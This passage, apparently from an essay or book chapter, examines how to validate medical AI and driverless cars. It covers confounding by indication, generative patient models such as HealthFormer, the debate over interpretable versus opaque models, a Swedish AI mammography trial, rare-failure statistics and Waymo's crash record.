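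Tests in which the model also receives a written report are harder to interpret. In *ModaLens* (2026), balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 77.0% with the radiologist's report alone and 71.7% with the report and the image. But the correct answers came from the reports, so a model would lose marks for noticing something in the image that the radiologist had missed. In *IMCBench* (2026), which used simulated medical conversations, removing the image made answers less safe on average, and the effect was clear for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, and Lotfinia and colleagues' swaps can be repeated on each new one without access to its weights.

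### What a result from another hospital leaves open

A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital because the patients are sicker, the scanner is different, the labels are defined differently, or the model relied on a cue that is absent there. These causes need different remedies, but an auditor can't tell them apart from the fall in accuracy alone. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes to separate the effect of patient mix by scoring how closely each new patient resembles those the model was developed on. In its tests on several hospitals, prediction errors grew as patients became less similar. If a model does well on the similar patients and badly on the others, the mix of patients is a likely cause. If it does badly on both groups, the auditor still has to find out why.

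Good results at a new hospital don't prove that a model recognises the disease either. The Covid-19 networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals, so some of their remaining accuracy may have come from these cues. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could pass tests at every hospital that uses this treatment, but miss emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet.

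Success at several hospitals is also a limited guide to performance at the next one. If hospitals were random draws from one population, then after tests at four of them, a fifth would have a one in five chance of having the lowest AUROC, since each of the five would be equally likely to be the lowest. After tests at 13, the chance would be one in 14. But the hospitals in validation studies are not a random sample. In the review of intensive care models, 80% of the externally validated studies used some version of MIMIC, a public database from a single American hospital.

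## Can a learned patient model predict what a treatment will do?

Tests at a new hospital compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients after their doctors had chosen a treatment. A doctor who is still choosing needs to know how the same patient would fare under each option, but the records contain only the outcome of the chosen one. Several research groups now train networks on large collections of records to simulate the other options too, and some call these networks medical world models. How far doctors can trust the simulations depends partly on why past patients got the treatments they did.

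### When sicker patients get more treatment

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same infection, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
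| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The treatment lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often overall, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill. To estimate the effect of the treatment, we have to compare like with like. We take the death rates within each group and weight them by the group's share of all patients, which is one half:

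Deaths if everyone is treated: ½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%

Deaths if nobody is treated: ½ × 50% + ½ × 10% = 30%

Epidemiologists call the misleading pattern confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. *Rethinking World Models for Biosignals* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one reason a model can forecast well without learning what a treatment does.

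A network trained on these records without any information about severity should predict a 33% risk of death for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. These predictions are as accurate as possible, and a held-out test would confirm them, as would a test at a second hospital where doctors choose whom to treat in the same way. But if the first hospital used the model to decide whom to treat, it would treat nobody, and deaths would rise from the present 25.5% to 30%. The error would show up only where doctors choose differently. At a hospital that treats everyone, for example, 22.5% of patients would die instead of the predicted 33%.

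Confounding can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose doctors treated 20 of the severe patients and 80 of the mild ones, as they might with an operation that only fitter patients can tolerate. With death rates in each group unchanged, 12% of treated patients and 42% of untreated patients would die. The records would correctly show that the treatment helps, but the apparent benefit of 30 percentage points would be four times the real one.

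### What records alone cannot determine

Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: what we observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that complete knowledge of one level almost never settles the questions at the next, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Here "almost never" means that a causal system picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

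In the infection example, if nobody recorded severity, the data consist of 33 deaths among 100 treated patients and 18 among 100 untreated ones. The account above explains these numbers, but so does one in which doctors chose who to treat by coin toss and the treatment raised the risk of death from 18% to 33%. Both accounts predict the same records however many patients we add, so we cannot find out which is true by using a larger network or database.

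A randomised trial would settle that question but not every question about individuals. Suppose 30% of patients died without the treatment and 22.5% died with it. The treatment may have saved 7.5% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have saved the full 30% and killed a different 22.5%. Each patient got only one of the two options, so the results fit either possibility.

The theorem concerns data without further assumptions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, list three assumptions that allow researchers to estimate effects from records by adjustment, as we did for severity:

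- **Consistency:** the recorded treatment is the one we are asking about, so a treated patient's outcome is the outcome that this treatment produces. A record that says "statin" without the drug or dose makes this doubtful.
- **Exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded features, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk if they had all received the same care. In other words, nothing unrecorded affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome.
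- **Positivity:** patients of every kind have some chance of getting each option. If doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, the records could not tell us how many would have died untreated.

Researchers can check positivity by counting. Fan and colleagues cite an audit of 945,707 patient-hours of hospital data, which found that some components of treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, always occur together. A model can still make a prediction for one component alone, but no patient's record supports that prediction. Exchangeability is harder to check, because researchers cannot find an unrecorded variable in the data. A causal diagram makes the assumption explicit, so a doctor can object to it.

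Treatment over time needs a further step. A patient's blood pressure after the first dose may guide the second dose, but the first dose also affected it, so simply comparing patients with equal blood pressure would hide part of the first dose's effect. The epidemiologist James Robins solved this problem with the g-formula. For two decisions, a₀ and a₁, it is

E[Y under a₀, a₁] = Σ E[Y | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁] × P(l₁ | l₀, a₀) × P(l₀)

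Y is the outcome, l₀ and l₁ describe the patient's condition before the first and second treatment decisions, and the sum is over all possible values of l₀ and l₁. In words, we start with a typical mix of patients, apply the first treatment, let their condition develop as it did in similar patients who got that treatment, apply the second treatment, and average the outcomes.

Fan and colleagues point out that a generative patient model does the same calculation if it repeatedly samples the patient's next condition under the treatments we specify. If the assumptions hold and the model is accurate, the average outcome gives the effect of those treatments. If the assumptions fail, the same model reproduces the pattern of doctors' past choices. It can predict the records equally well in both cases.

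### How generative patient models work

Most generative patient models work like language models. Developers turn each record into a chronological list of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and train a transformer to predict the next event. To simulate a future, a program samples an event from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats. If a patient dies in 64 of 256 simulated futures, the estimated risk of death is 25%.

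Delphi-2M, which Fan and colleagues summarise, learned from data on 400,000 UK Biobank participants. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate up to 20 years of a person's health. Its developers also tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. This is good evidence about forecasts under the care people usually receive, but it provides little evidence about what would happen under different care. Fan and colleagues note that models of this type generally mix the biology of disease with the practices of the health system.

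A model from the University of Tokyo Hospital shows this mixture. Akagi, Seki and colleagues trained it on records from more than 300,000 patients (*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, 2026), then edited the records of 195 Covid-19 admissions. They made patients up to 15 years older, or raised their C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) or creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function), and simulated the following week 256 times. Simulated deaths increased with each change. Prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir increased with C-reactive protein and decreased with creatinine, as expected, since guidelines advised caution with the drug in patients with weak kidneys.

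The prescribing pattern reflects doctors' decisions, so the model had learned their habits as well as the course of the disease. If someone added a remdesivir prescription to a record, the model might treat it as a sign that the patient was seriously ill. Akagi and colleagues did not try this because, they say, simulating treatment choices requires causal modelling, which they left for later work. They also compared the edited simulations with the real death rate, not with simulations of the unedited records, so a model that overestimated everybody's risk would have seemed to respond to the edits. Simulated deaths rose further with larger edits, which is better evidence that the model did respond.

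*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 110,513 hospital stays from the American database MIMIC-IV. The models predict the results of laboratory tests. When the patient receives a drug or procedure, the models make no prediction for that event, but it enters the patient's history and can influence later predictions. On 579 held-out stays, the largest model's average error on numerical results was 26%, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model.

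This test scores predictions only under the treatments that doctors actually gave. The simulated patients' diagnoses come from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so the model has information that no doctor has on the first day. The model also receives the list of tests as doctors ordered them. For 86% of the 272 common laboratory tests in a study that Fan and colleagues cite, the mere fact that a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival.

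Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, came closer to testing treatments. Their model summarises each six-hour period of a hospital stay as a vector z and predicts the next vector from the last change, Δz, and the drugs given, a:

next z = z + F(z, a) × Δz

The network computes the matrix F from the patient's condition and the drugs. If a patient's condition is stable, Δz is zero and the predicted next state is the same whatever drug the patient gets. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. An auditor could find it by reading the equation, without running the model.

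Lee and colleagues simulated giving five classes of drug to untreated patients in two databases and compared the results with similar patients who had really received them. In every case, the simulated treatment moved the untreated group closer to the treated one, by 13% to 44% of the distance between them. The simulated response also correlated more strongly with the observed response to the same class of drug (0.40 on average) than with responses to the other classes (0.25), so the model does distinguish between drugs. But the recorded difference between treated and untreated patients, against which the model was tested, is itself confounded if the matching missed anything important. In the infection example, a model without information about severity would have matched the treated patients perfectly by predicting that treatment increases deaths. Lee and colleagues warn against reading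 their simulations as causal effects.

### HealthFormer and the nutrition trial

Randomised trials are a better test because chance decides who gets the treatment. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues presented HealthFormer in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (April 2026) and compared it with more evidence from randomised trials than was used for the other models described here.

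HealthFormer is a transformer with 139 million parameters, trained on data from the Human Phenotype Project. The project has collected 667 kinds of measurement from 15,319 people, including blood tests, body scans, sleep recordings, glucose monitoring, gut bacteria, diet and medication. The researchers held out about a fifth of the participants for testing. A user names a measurement and a future date, and the model returns a probability for each range of values. To simulate a drug, the user adds entries for it to the person's record and queries the model again. The model had few examples of drug effects to learn from, because only 29% of participants had any medication entry and these entries make up about 0.1% of the data.

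HealthFormer predicted measurements two years ahead only slightly better than a simple alternative, which used a separate linear regression for each measurement. Each regression used the measurement's earlier value and the person's age, sex and body mass index. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.001 higher on average for HealthFormer. The difference was statistically significant in 57 cases, and HealthFormer did better in 51 of them.

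The nutrition trial included 200 people who were not in the training data and who followed personalised diets for six months. HealthFormer's predictions of how much each person would change correlated with the actual changes at 0.78 for diastolic blood pressure, 0.63 for body mass index and 0.61 for fasting glucose. The correlation for triglycerides was 0.89, but it was based on no more than 15 people.

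For these predictions, the model had six months of glucose readings and food logs, along with any clinic measurements taken during the trial. Weight loss at the sixth month is easy to predict if someone has already lost five kilograms by the third. When the model had only the measurements from before the diet, the average correlation over the six best-measured outcomes fell from 0.64 to 0.39.

Even a correlation of 0.39 may not require any information about diets. People with an unusually high first reading tend to have a lower second one, because the first was partly due to chance. If two readings have the same spread and a correlation of r, predicting the change from the first reading alone gives a correlation of √((1 − r)/2), which is also 0.39 when r = 0.7. Lutsker and colleagues did not report this baseline for the trial. HealthFormer did beat a prediction of no change on nine of ten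 outcomes.

A more basic limit is that individual correlations show only which people on the diet improved most, and those people might have improved without it. Lutsker and colleagues accept this. For the diet's average effect, they report that the model's interval overlapped the trial's for all seven outcomes they compared. But the trial found a clear direction for only two of the seven, and an interval that includes zero is easy to overlap. The same research group ran both the trial and the Human Phenotype Project, using the same glucose monitors and diet logs, so the trial does not test how well the model works elsewhere.

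### Forty-one comparisons with published trials

Lutsker and colleagues then compared HealthFormer's predictions with 41 published results for drugs, exercise and combinations of treatments. They did not have the trials' individual data, so for each trial they generated 200 artificial patients with about the same average age, weight and test results as the real participants, and simulated them with and without the treatment. All 41 published effects were reductions, and the model predicted the direction correctly each time. The predicted size fell within the published 95% confidence interval for 30 of them (73%).

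| Treatment and outcome | HealthFormer's prediction | Published result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5–19.7) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5–38.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43–49) |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5–8.5) |
| Chlorthalidone, systolic blood pressure | 7.7% | 8.2% (7.2–9.2) |
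| Losartan, systolic blood pressure | 15.0% | 17.4% (16.7–17.9) |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5–3.3) |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% (2.0–4.5) |
| Semaglutide, HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 11.4% | 19.3% (16.9–21.6) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8–16.0) |

The agreement in direction is weak evidence that the model can predict treatment effects, because the published effect was an improvement in all 41 comparisons. A rule that always predicts improvement would also score 41 out of 41. The paper's methods section mentions two harmful effects, a rise in HbA1c with statins and a fall in HDL ("good") cholesterol with beta-blockers, but neither is among the 41 results. The methods section also counts 43 comparisons, and the paper does not explain the difference.

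The researchers say they set four criteria in advance for choosing trials. The treatment had to appear at least 30 times in the training data. HealthFormer had to predict the outcome with a correlation of at least 0.30 on held-out people. The trial had to describe its participants in enough detail to imitate them, and it had to report an effect with a confidence interval. These criteria are reasonable, but they restrict the conclusion to common treatments and to outcomes the model already predicts fairly well. They also leave the researchers room to choose among trials, since many trials of common drugs would meet the two reporting criteria and the paper does not describe a systematic search.

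Predicting the size of an effect is a harder test, but the paper gives no simple baseline for this either. If we predict 8% for each of the five blood pressure results in the table, the prediction falls within the published interval for two of them. HealthFormer's predictions also do so for two. The average error is 4.1 points for the constant and 3.5 for HealthFormer. We chose the constant after seeing the results, so the comparison favors it. A more useful baseline would be the average effect of similar drugs in earlier trials, which a pharmacist could look up.

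The effect sizes are also not quite comparable. The published figures are changes from the start of each trial, which can include improvement that would have happened anyway. HealthFormer's figures exclude that improvement because they are differences between treated and untreated simulations.

In other simulations, HealthFormer predicted effects specific to each drug, which is the best evidence that it learned more than "treatment helps". Adding rosuvastatin lowered predicted LDL cholesterol but left thyroid hormone and haemoglobin unchanged. Allopurinol, a gout drug, lowered predicted uric acid without affecting haemoglobin, and iron raised predicted haemoglobin without affecting uric acid. The researchers also count it as a success that statins left predicted HbA1c unchanged, but this is doubtful because their own methods section lists a rise in HbA1c as a known effect of statins.

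The HealthFormer paper argues that differences between statins must reflect pharmacology, because all statins have the same confounding by indication. But doctors also choose between statins, and may give the stronger ones to patients with higher cholesterol. In the comparison with trials, HealthFormer predicted almost the same effect for rosuvastatin and atorvastatin, although the effects measured in the trials differed by nine points.

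All 41 outcomes are measurements such as cholesterol, blood pressure and weight, for which confounding is probably less of a problem than for deaths. A strong statin lowers cholesterol so much that comparing a person's levels before and after treatment will usually show the right direction of effect, whoever gets the drug. Deaths can't be compared this way, and how ill a patient was beforehand can easily outweigh the treatment's effect, as in the infection example. Getting the direction right for cholesterol is therefore weak evidence that a model would get it right for survival.

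Lutsker and colleagues acknowledge that HealthFormer "learns associational rather than causal predictions" and say they do not present it as a causal engine.

### The evidence that each clinical claim needs

Fan and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and screened 1,455 separate records. Only 14 studies met their strict definition, which requires a learned model of how a patient or environment changes over time, tested on medical data. The review gives the minimum evidence needed for each of four kinds of claim. Each claim in the table also needs the evidence listed in the rows above it.

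| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The patient will develop as forecast under usual care | Tests on later data from other institutions; calibrated uncertainty for each time horizon |
| The patient will develop as forecast under a particular treatment | Predictions that respond to the treatment in the known direction; a documented list of treatments |
| One treatment would be better than another for this patient | A causal question stated in advance; an analysis designed to imitate a specific trial; checks that similar patients received each option; estimates of how much hidden confounding could matter; comparison with randomised trials |
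| Following the model's plan improves outcomes safely | A safety case; staged tests on new patients; monitoring after introduction |

Delphi-2M's test in Denmark supports the first claim. HealthFormer's comparisons with trials support the second and supply one of the items needed for the third. Lutsker and colleagues say that others could add imitations of specific trials for particular outcomes.

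As a further check, Bao and colleagues propose comparing forecasts made from the same patient history with and without information about the treatment. Patients' health often follows much the same course whether or not they are treated, so a model may forecast well while making almost no use of the treatment information. If removing that information hardly changes the accuracy, good forecasts provide little evidence about what the model has learned about treatments.

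A program that searches a learned patient model for the best treatment plan tends to pick plans whose benefits the model overestimates. In an early, well-known case, researchers trained the AI Clinician on intensive care records to choose fluids and drugs for sepsis. They estimated that it made better choices than the doctors did. In later analyses, researchers cautioned that such estimates depend heavily on how the patient's condition and the goal are defined, and they questioned whether the gains were real.

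### When past agreement supports a prediction about an untested treatment

A model that has predicted many trials correctly deserves somewhat more trust on the next one, if that trial is similar. HealthFormer made no errors in direction across 41 comparisons, but these are not independent, since six come from a single statin trial. If they were independent random draws from some population of treatments and outcomes, the true error rate would probably be below about 7%. The comparisons also represent only treatments that work, so they don't show whether HealthFormer would correctly predict that an untested drug does nothing or causes harm.

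HealthFormer cannot simulate a new drug, because it has no entry for a drug that none of its participants took. It can only simulate known treatments for new purposes, in new combinations or in new kinds of patient. In past tests, it predicted the main effect of ordinary blood pressure and diabetes drugs fairly well. It predicted only a little over half the actual effect of the strongest drugs, and more than three times the actual effect of empagliflozin on blood pressure, which is not the drug's main target. Its predictions for new uses therefore deserve more trust when they concern the main effect of an ordinary drug than when they concern a very strong drug or a secondary effect.

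A more convincing set of trials would include treatments that failed and cases in which the records had misled researchers. For years, women who took hormone therapy after menopause had less heart disease than those who did not, but a large randomised trial in 2002 found no protection. If a model trained only on records from before the trial had predicted its result, that would have shown that the model could correct for who chose the therapy. Agreement between predictions and trial results would also be stronger evidence if the researchers published their predictions before the trial ended, and if the model's predictions were more accurate than the average effect of similar drugs.

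The trials should also measure what matters to patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL, but its developer stopped the main trial in 2006 because more people died on the drug than without it. A model that predicted both changes perfectly would have made the drug look promising.

Some of HealthFormer's other simulations have no directly comparable trial, according to Lutsker and colleagues. In one, they simulated a breathing machine for sleep apnoea by reducing the number of breathing interruptions in each person's record by 75%, and the model predicted lower blood pressure, blood sugar and triglycerides. But people with few interruptions also tend to weigh less, so the model may have predicted the measurements of lighter people, and a breathing machine reduces interruptions without making anyone lighter. Lutsker and colleagues present these simulations as candidates for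 future trials, where a wrong prediction would waste researchers' time and money but would not decide a patient's treatment.

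## Are good outcomes enough if the model cannot be inspected?

A randomised trial can show that a treatment helps patients even if nobody knows why it works. If a model's advice counts as a treatment, a good trial might remove the need to understand the model. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this view in 2019, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022).

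### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone learned how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. London argues that this is normal in medicine, where trial results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this belief was wrong.

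Human judgement is opaque too. A radiologist can give reasons for calling a shadow suspicious, but people often invent such reasons afterwards. London concludes that patients are better served by whatever works best. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since choosing a readable model that misses more cancers than an opaque one leads to more deaths.

London argues that high accuracy on held-out data is not enough. In London's view, developers should also compare a model with standard care in trials that measure what matters to patients, and hospitals should use it only for the tasks it was tested on. London says the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records holds under usual care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who can safely go home. I think that is right, but somebody has to notice the mistake, as the researchers did when one program expressed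 the pattern as a readable rule. A trial of sending home patients the model rated low-risk might also have revealed the problem, but only after some of them had died.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could do patients a lot of good. They object to the assumption that a more accurate model leads to better care, because patients benefit only if doctors act on the model's output. People tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake or finding it opaque. Doctors might therefore ignore an accurate opaque model but follow a slightly less accurate one that they understand. Even if this preference is only a prejudice, it gives developers a reason to build the model doctors understand.

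This is a good objection to choosing models by accuracy alone. It applies less to a trial that measures patients' outcomes, because such a trial will show no benefit if doctors ignore the model. A trial could also compare a readable model with an opaque one, which would test whether doctors' understanding of the readable model makes up for its lower accuracy.

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that models and their inputs change. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and every year, but developers can replace a model's weights, and even an unchanged model gets different inputs when a hospital buys a new scanner. Grote makes this the main objection to London. The effects measured in drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, though philosophers dispute how far, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Grote gives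 the example of a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many photographs at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

Drugs are also used in circumstances that trials did not cover, since patients differ in their genes, their other illnesses and the medicines they take. But knowing how a drug works helps doctors anticipate some of its effects. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the blood will give less of it to a patient with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such patients. Without that knowledge, the doctor has only the trial's average result, which may not hold for this patient. Knowing the mechanism can also suggest new uses. In the 1970s researchers found that aspirin blocks the production of substances involved in pain and blood clotting, which helped to explain why small daily doses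 might prevent heart attacks. They still needed trials to confirm the benefit, because a plausible mechanism can be wrong, as it was for radical mastectomy.

Grote also considers a proposal by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, who would base trust in a model on verification and validation, robustness tests, its record in earlier use, and expert knowledge. Grote finds the list sensible but too vague, because it sets no required level of accuracy or robustness. Their formal definition would count a model as reliable even if it were only slightly better than a poor predecessor.

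Grote prefers models with some readable parts, and presents this partly as a value judgement. Grote would choose a system whose workings are reasonably well known and stable over one that performs superbly but can go badly wrong. But readable parts don't guarantee stability. The mammography model had them and still performed worse on data from new sources.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best current example for London's side is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped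 them detect cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. This rate is a much better measure of failure than disagreement with a radiologist's label, because a later diagnosis shows that screening either missed the cancer or came too early to detect it.

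| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and it narrowly met that standard. AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload.

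The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, a difference of nearly 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two differences would be similar if the AI had mainly caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

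These results didn't require anyone to understand the network, and they would be valid even if it used a cue that no radiologist would recognise. For a health service with similar patients, equipment and staff, they are better evidence than any saliency map. They don't show that the system would work without radiologists, who read every mammogram in the trial. They also don't show that it would do as well with another manufacturer's scanner, or in a population with different rates of disease or denser breasts. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density within the trial, which is reassuring about moderate differences in age or density.

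Software versions are a harder problem because the results of a trial with two years of follow-up apply to software that is at least two years old. Here, just over three years passed between the last woman's enrolment and the publication of the interval cancer results. Developers could run a new version on the trial's stored mammograms, since the outcomes are now known. This would quickly measure the new version's accuracy, but not how radiologists respond to its advice.

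### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure?

A trial of this size can measure common errors well. It provides much less information about rare ones, even if none occurs. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

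(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1%. A system with a 1% failure rate would have no failures in 300 cases about one time in twenty.

If a particular kind of failure never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, its true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. In a national programme that screens a million women a year, that would be up to 57 failures a year. This calculation assumes that somebody would have recognised the failure when it happened.

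For cars, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a well-known version of this calculation in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is lower, the fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. If one death occurred, it would have to drive about 435 million miles in total. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death.

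The formula depends on the cases being independent and typical of future use. Three hundred X-rays from one scanner provide little evidence of how the model will perform on X-rays from another. Copies of one program also share their faults, so a thousand cars running the same software might all misread an unusual junction in the same way, which a thousand human drivers are unlikely to do.

Inferring safety from clean miles also assumes that the system stays the same. If developers retrain a model after 275 million clean miles, the new model has not driven any of them, so they count as evidence for it only if there is some other reason to believe it is no worse. With an explicit model, an engineer may be able to show that a change affects only one calculation. But retraining an end-to-end network can alter its response to any input, even if only the random seed changes. Regulators therefore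 have to decide which updates need new evidence. A change of setting weakens the inference in the same way, because clean miles in Phoenix include no driving on snow.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has by far the best public record. Two analyses compare its cars, with nobody in the driver's seat, to human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Waymo publishes the other analysis.

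| | Insurance institute's study | Company's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Those with a serious injury or death |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.01 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 95% lower |

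The institute's study used independent methods, but some of its data came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so Teoh and colleagues had to use the company's figures. Driverless car companies also report tiny bumps that human drivers never would, so the three researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones an ordinary person would have reported. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's calculated crash rate.

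Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes. The overall result does not depend much on the mix of cities, since Waymo's rate is still about 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by the miles Waymo drove in each city.

The comparison group also differs in other ways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have driven more on slow streets or been especially good at avoiding crashes on faster ones, but there are no mileage figures by speed limit, so we can't tell which. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also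 reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its own airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not show that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

Both analyses exclude freeways, which, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

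The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes during the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound for Waymo of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo's longer record combines deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths alone.

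Waymo's total was about 220 million miles at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so its fleet drove as far in the next three months as in the whole period of the institute's study. But that total combines miles from many software releases. Judged on its own, a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was better than human drivers at avoiding such crashes. This would take about four weeks at the fleet's recent pace. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles without one, or eight months.

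Waymo tests each candidate release against its own acceptance criteria before introducing it, and later uses the crash record to check that this procedure works. The long record is therefore partly evidence about the company's testing, which may change less from month to month than the software does. It supports some confidence in the next release if the company keeps testing as carefully and the new release does not differ too much from earlier ones.

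A rare event can still matter more than a good average. In 2023 a car belonging to Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations the same month. Cruise had not published enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate.

Waymo's record is also only indirect evidence about end-to-end models. Waymo has described a partly end-to-end design, with a large learned model that also produces explicit intermediate results, such as the positions of other road users, and a separate check on the car's planned path. The cars also use detailed maps and can ask remote staff for advice in unusual situations. The crash figures measure all of this together. Tesla describes its driving software as a single network that goes from camera images to control of the car, which is much closer to end-to-end.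 Tesla is testing driverless cars too, but it has not published the mileage needed for a similar comparison, and most of its software's driving so far has been supervised by a person who could take over.

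## What do regulators ask for when there is no specification to check against?

Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria for each release. Companies that make medical devices or sell security products to governments usually also have to satisfy an outside examiner. These examiners designed their procedures for products that engineers had specified in writing. When part of a product is a learned model, they have to ask for other things, such as a description of its training data, a defined range of conditions for its use, and monitoring after sale.

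### From a hazard to a line of code

Suppose engineers are designing an insulin pump. One hazard is that it could deliver a fatal overdose, so they require that the pump never exceed a set dose in any hour. To enforce this, they design a module that adds up recent doses and blocks any dose that would pass the limit. A programmer writes the module in about forty lines of code, and a tester requests a dose just over the limit and checks that the pump doesn't deliver it.

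Engineers call this traceability. An auditor can follow the hazard forward to the test, or any line of code back to the requirement it serves. If the test fails, the fault must be in those forty lines, the design or the test itself. If doctors lower the maximum dose, the engineers know which lines to change and which tests to repeat.

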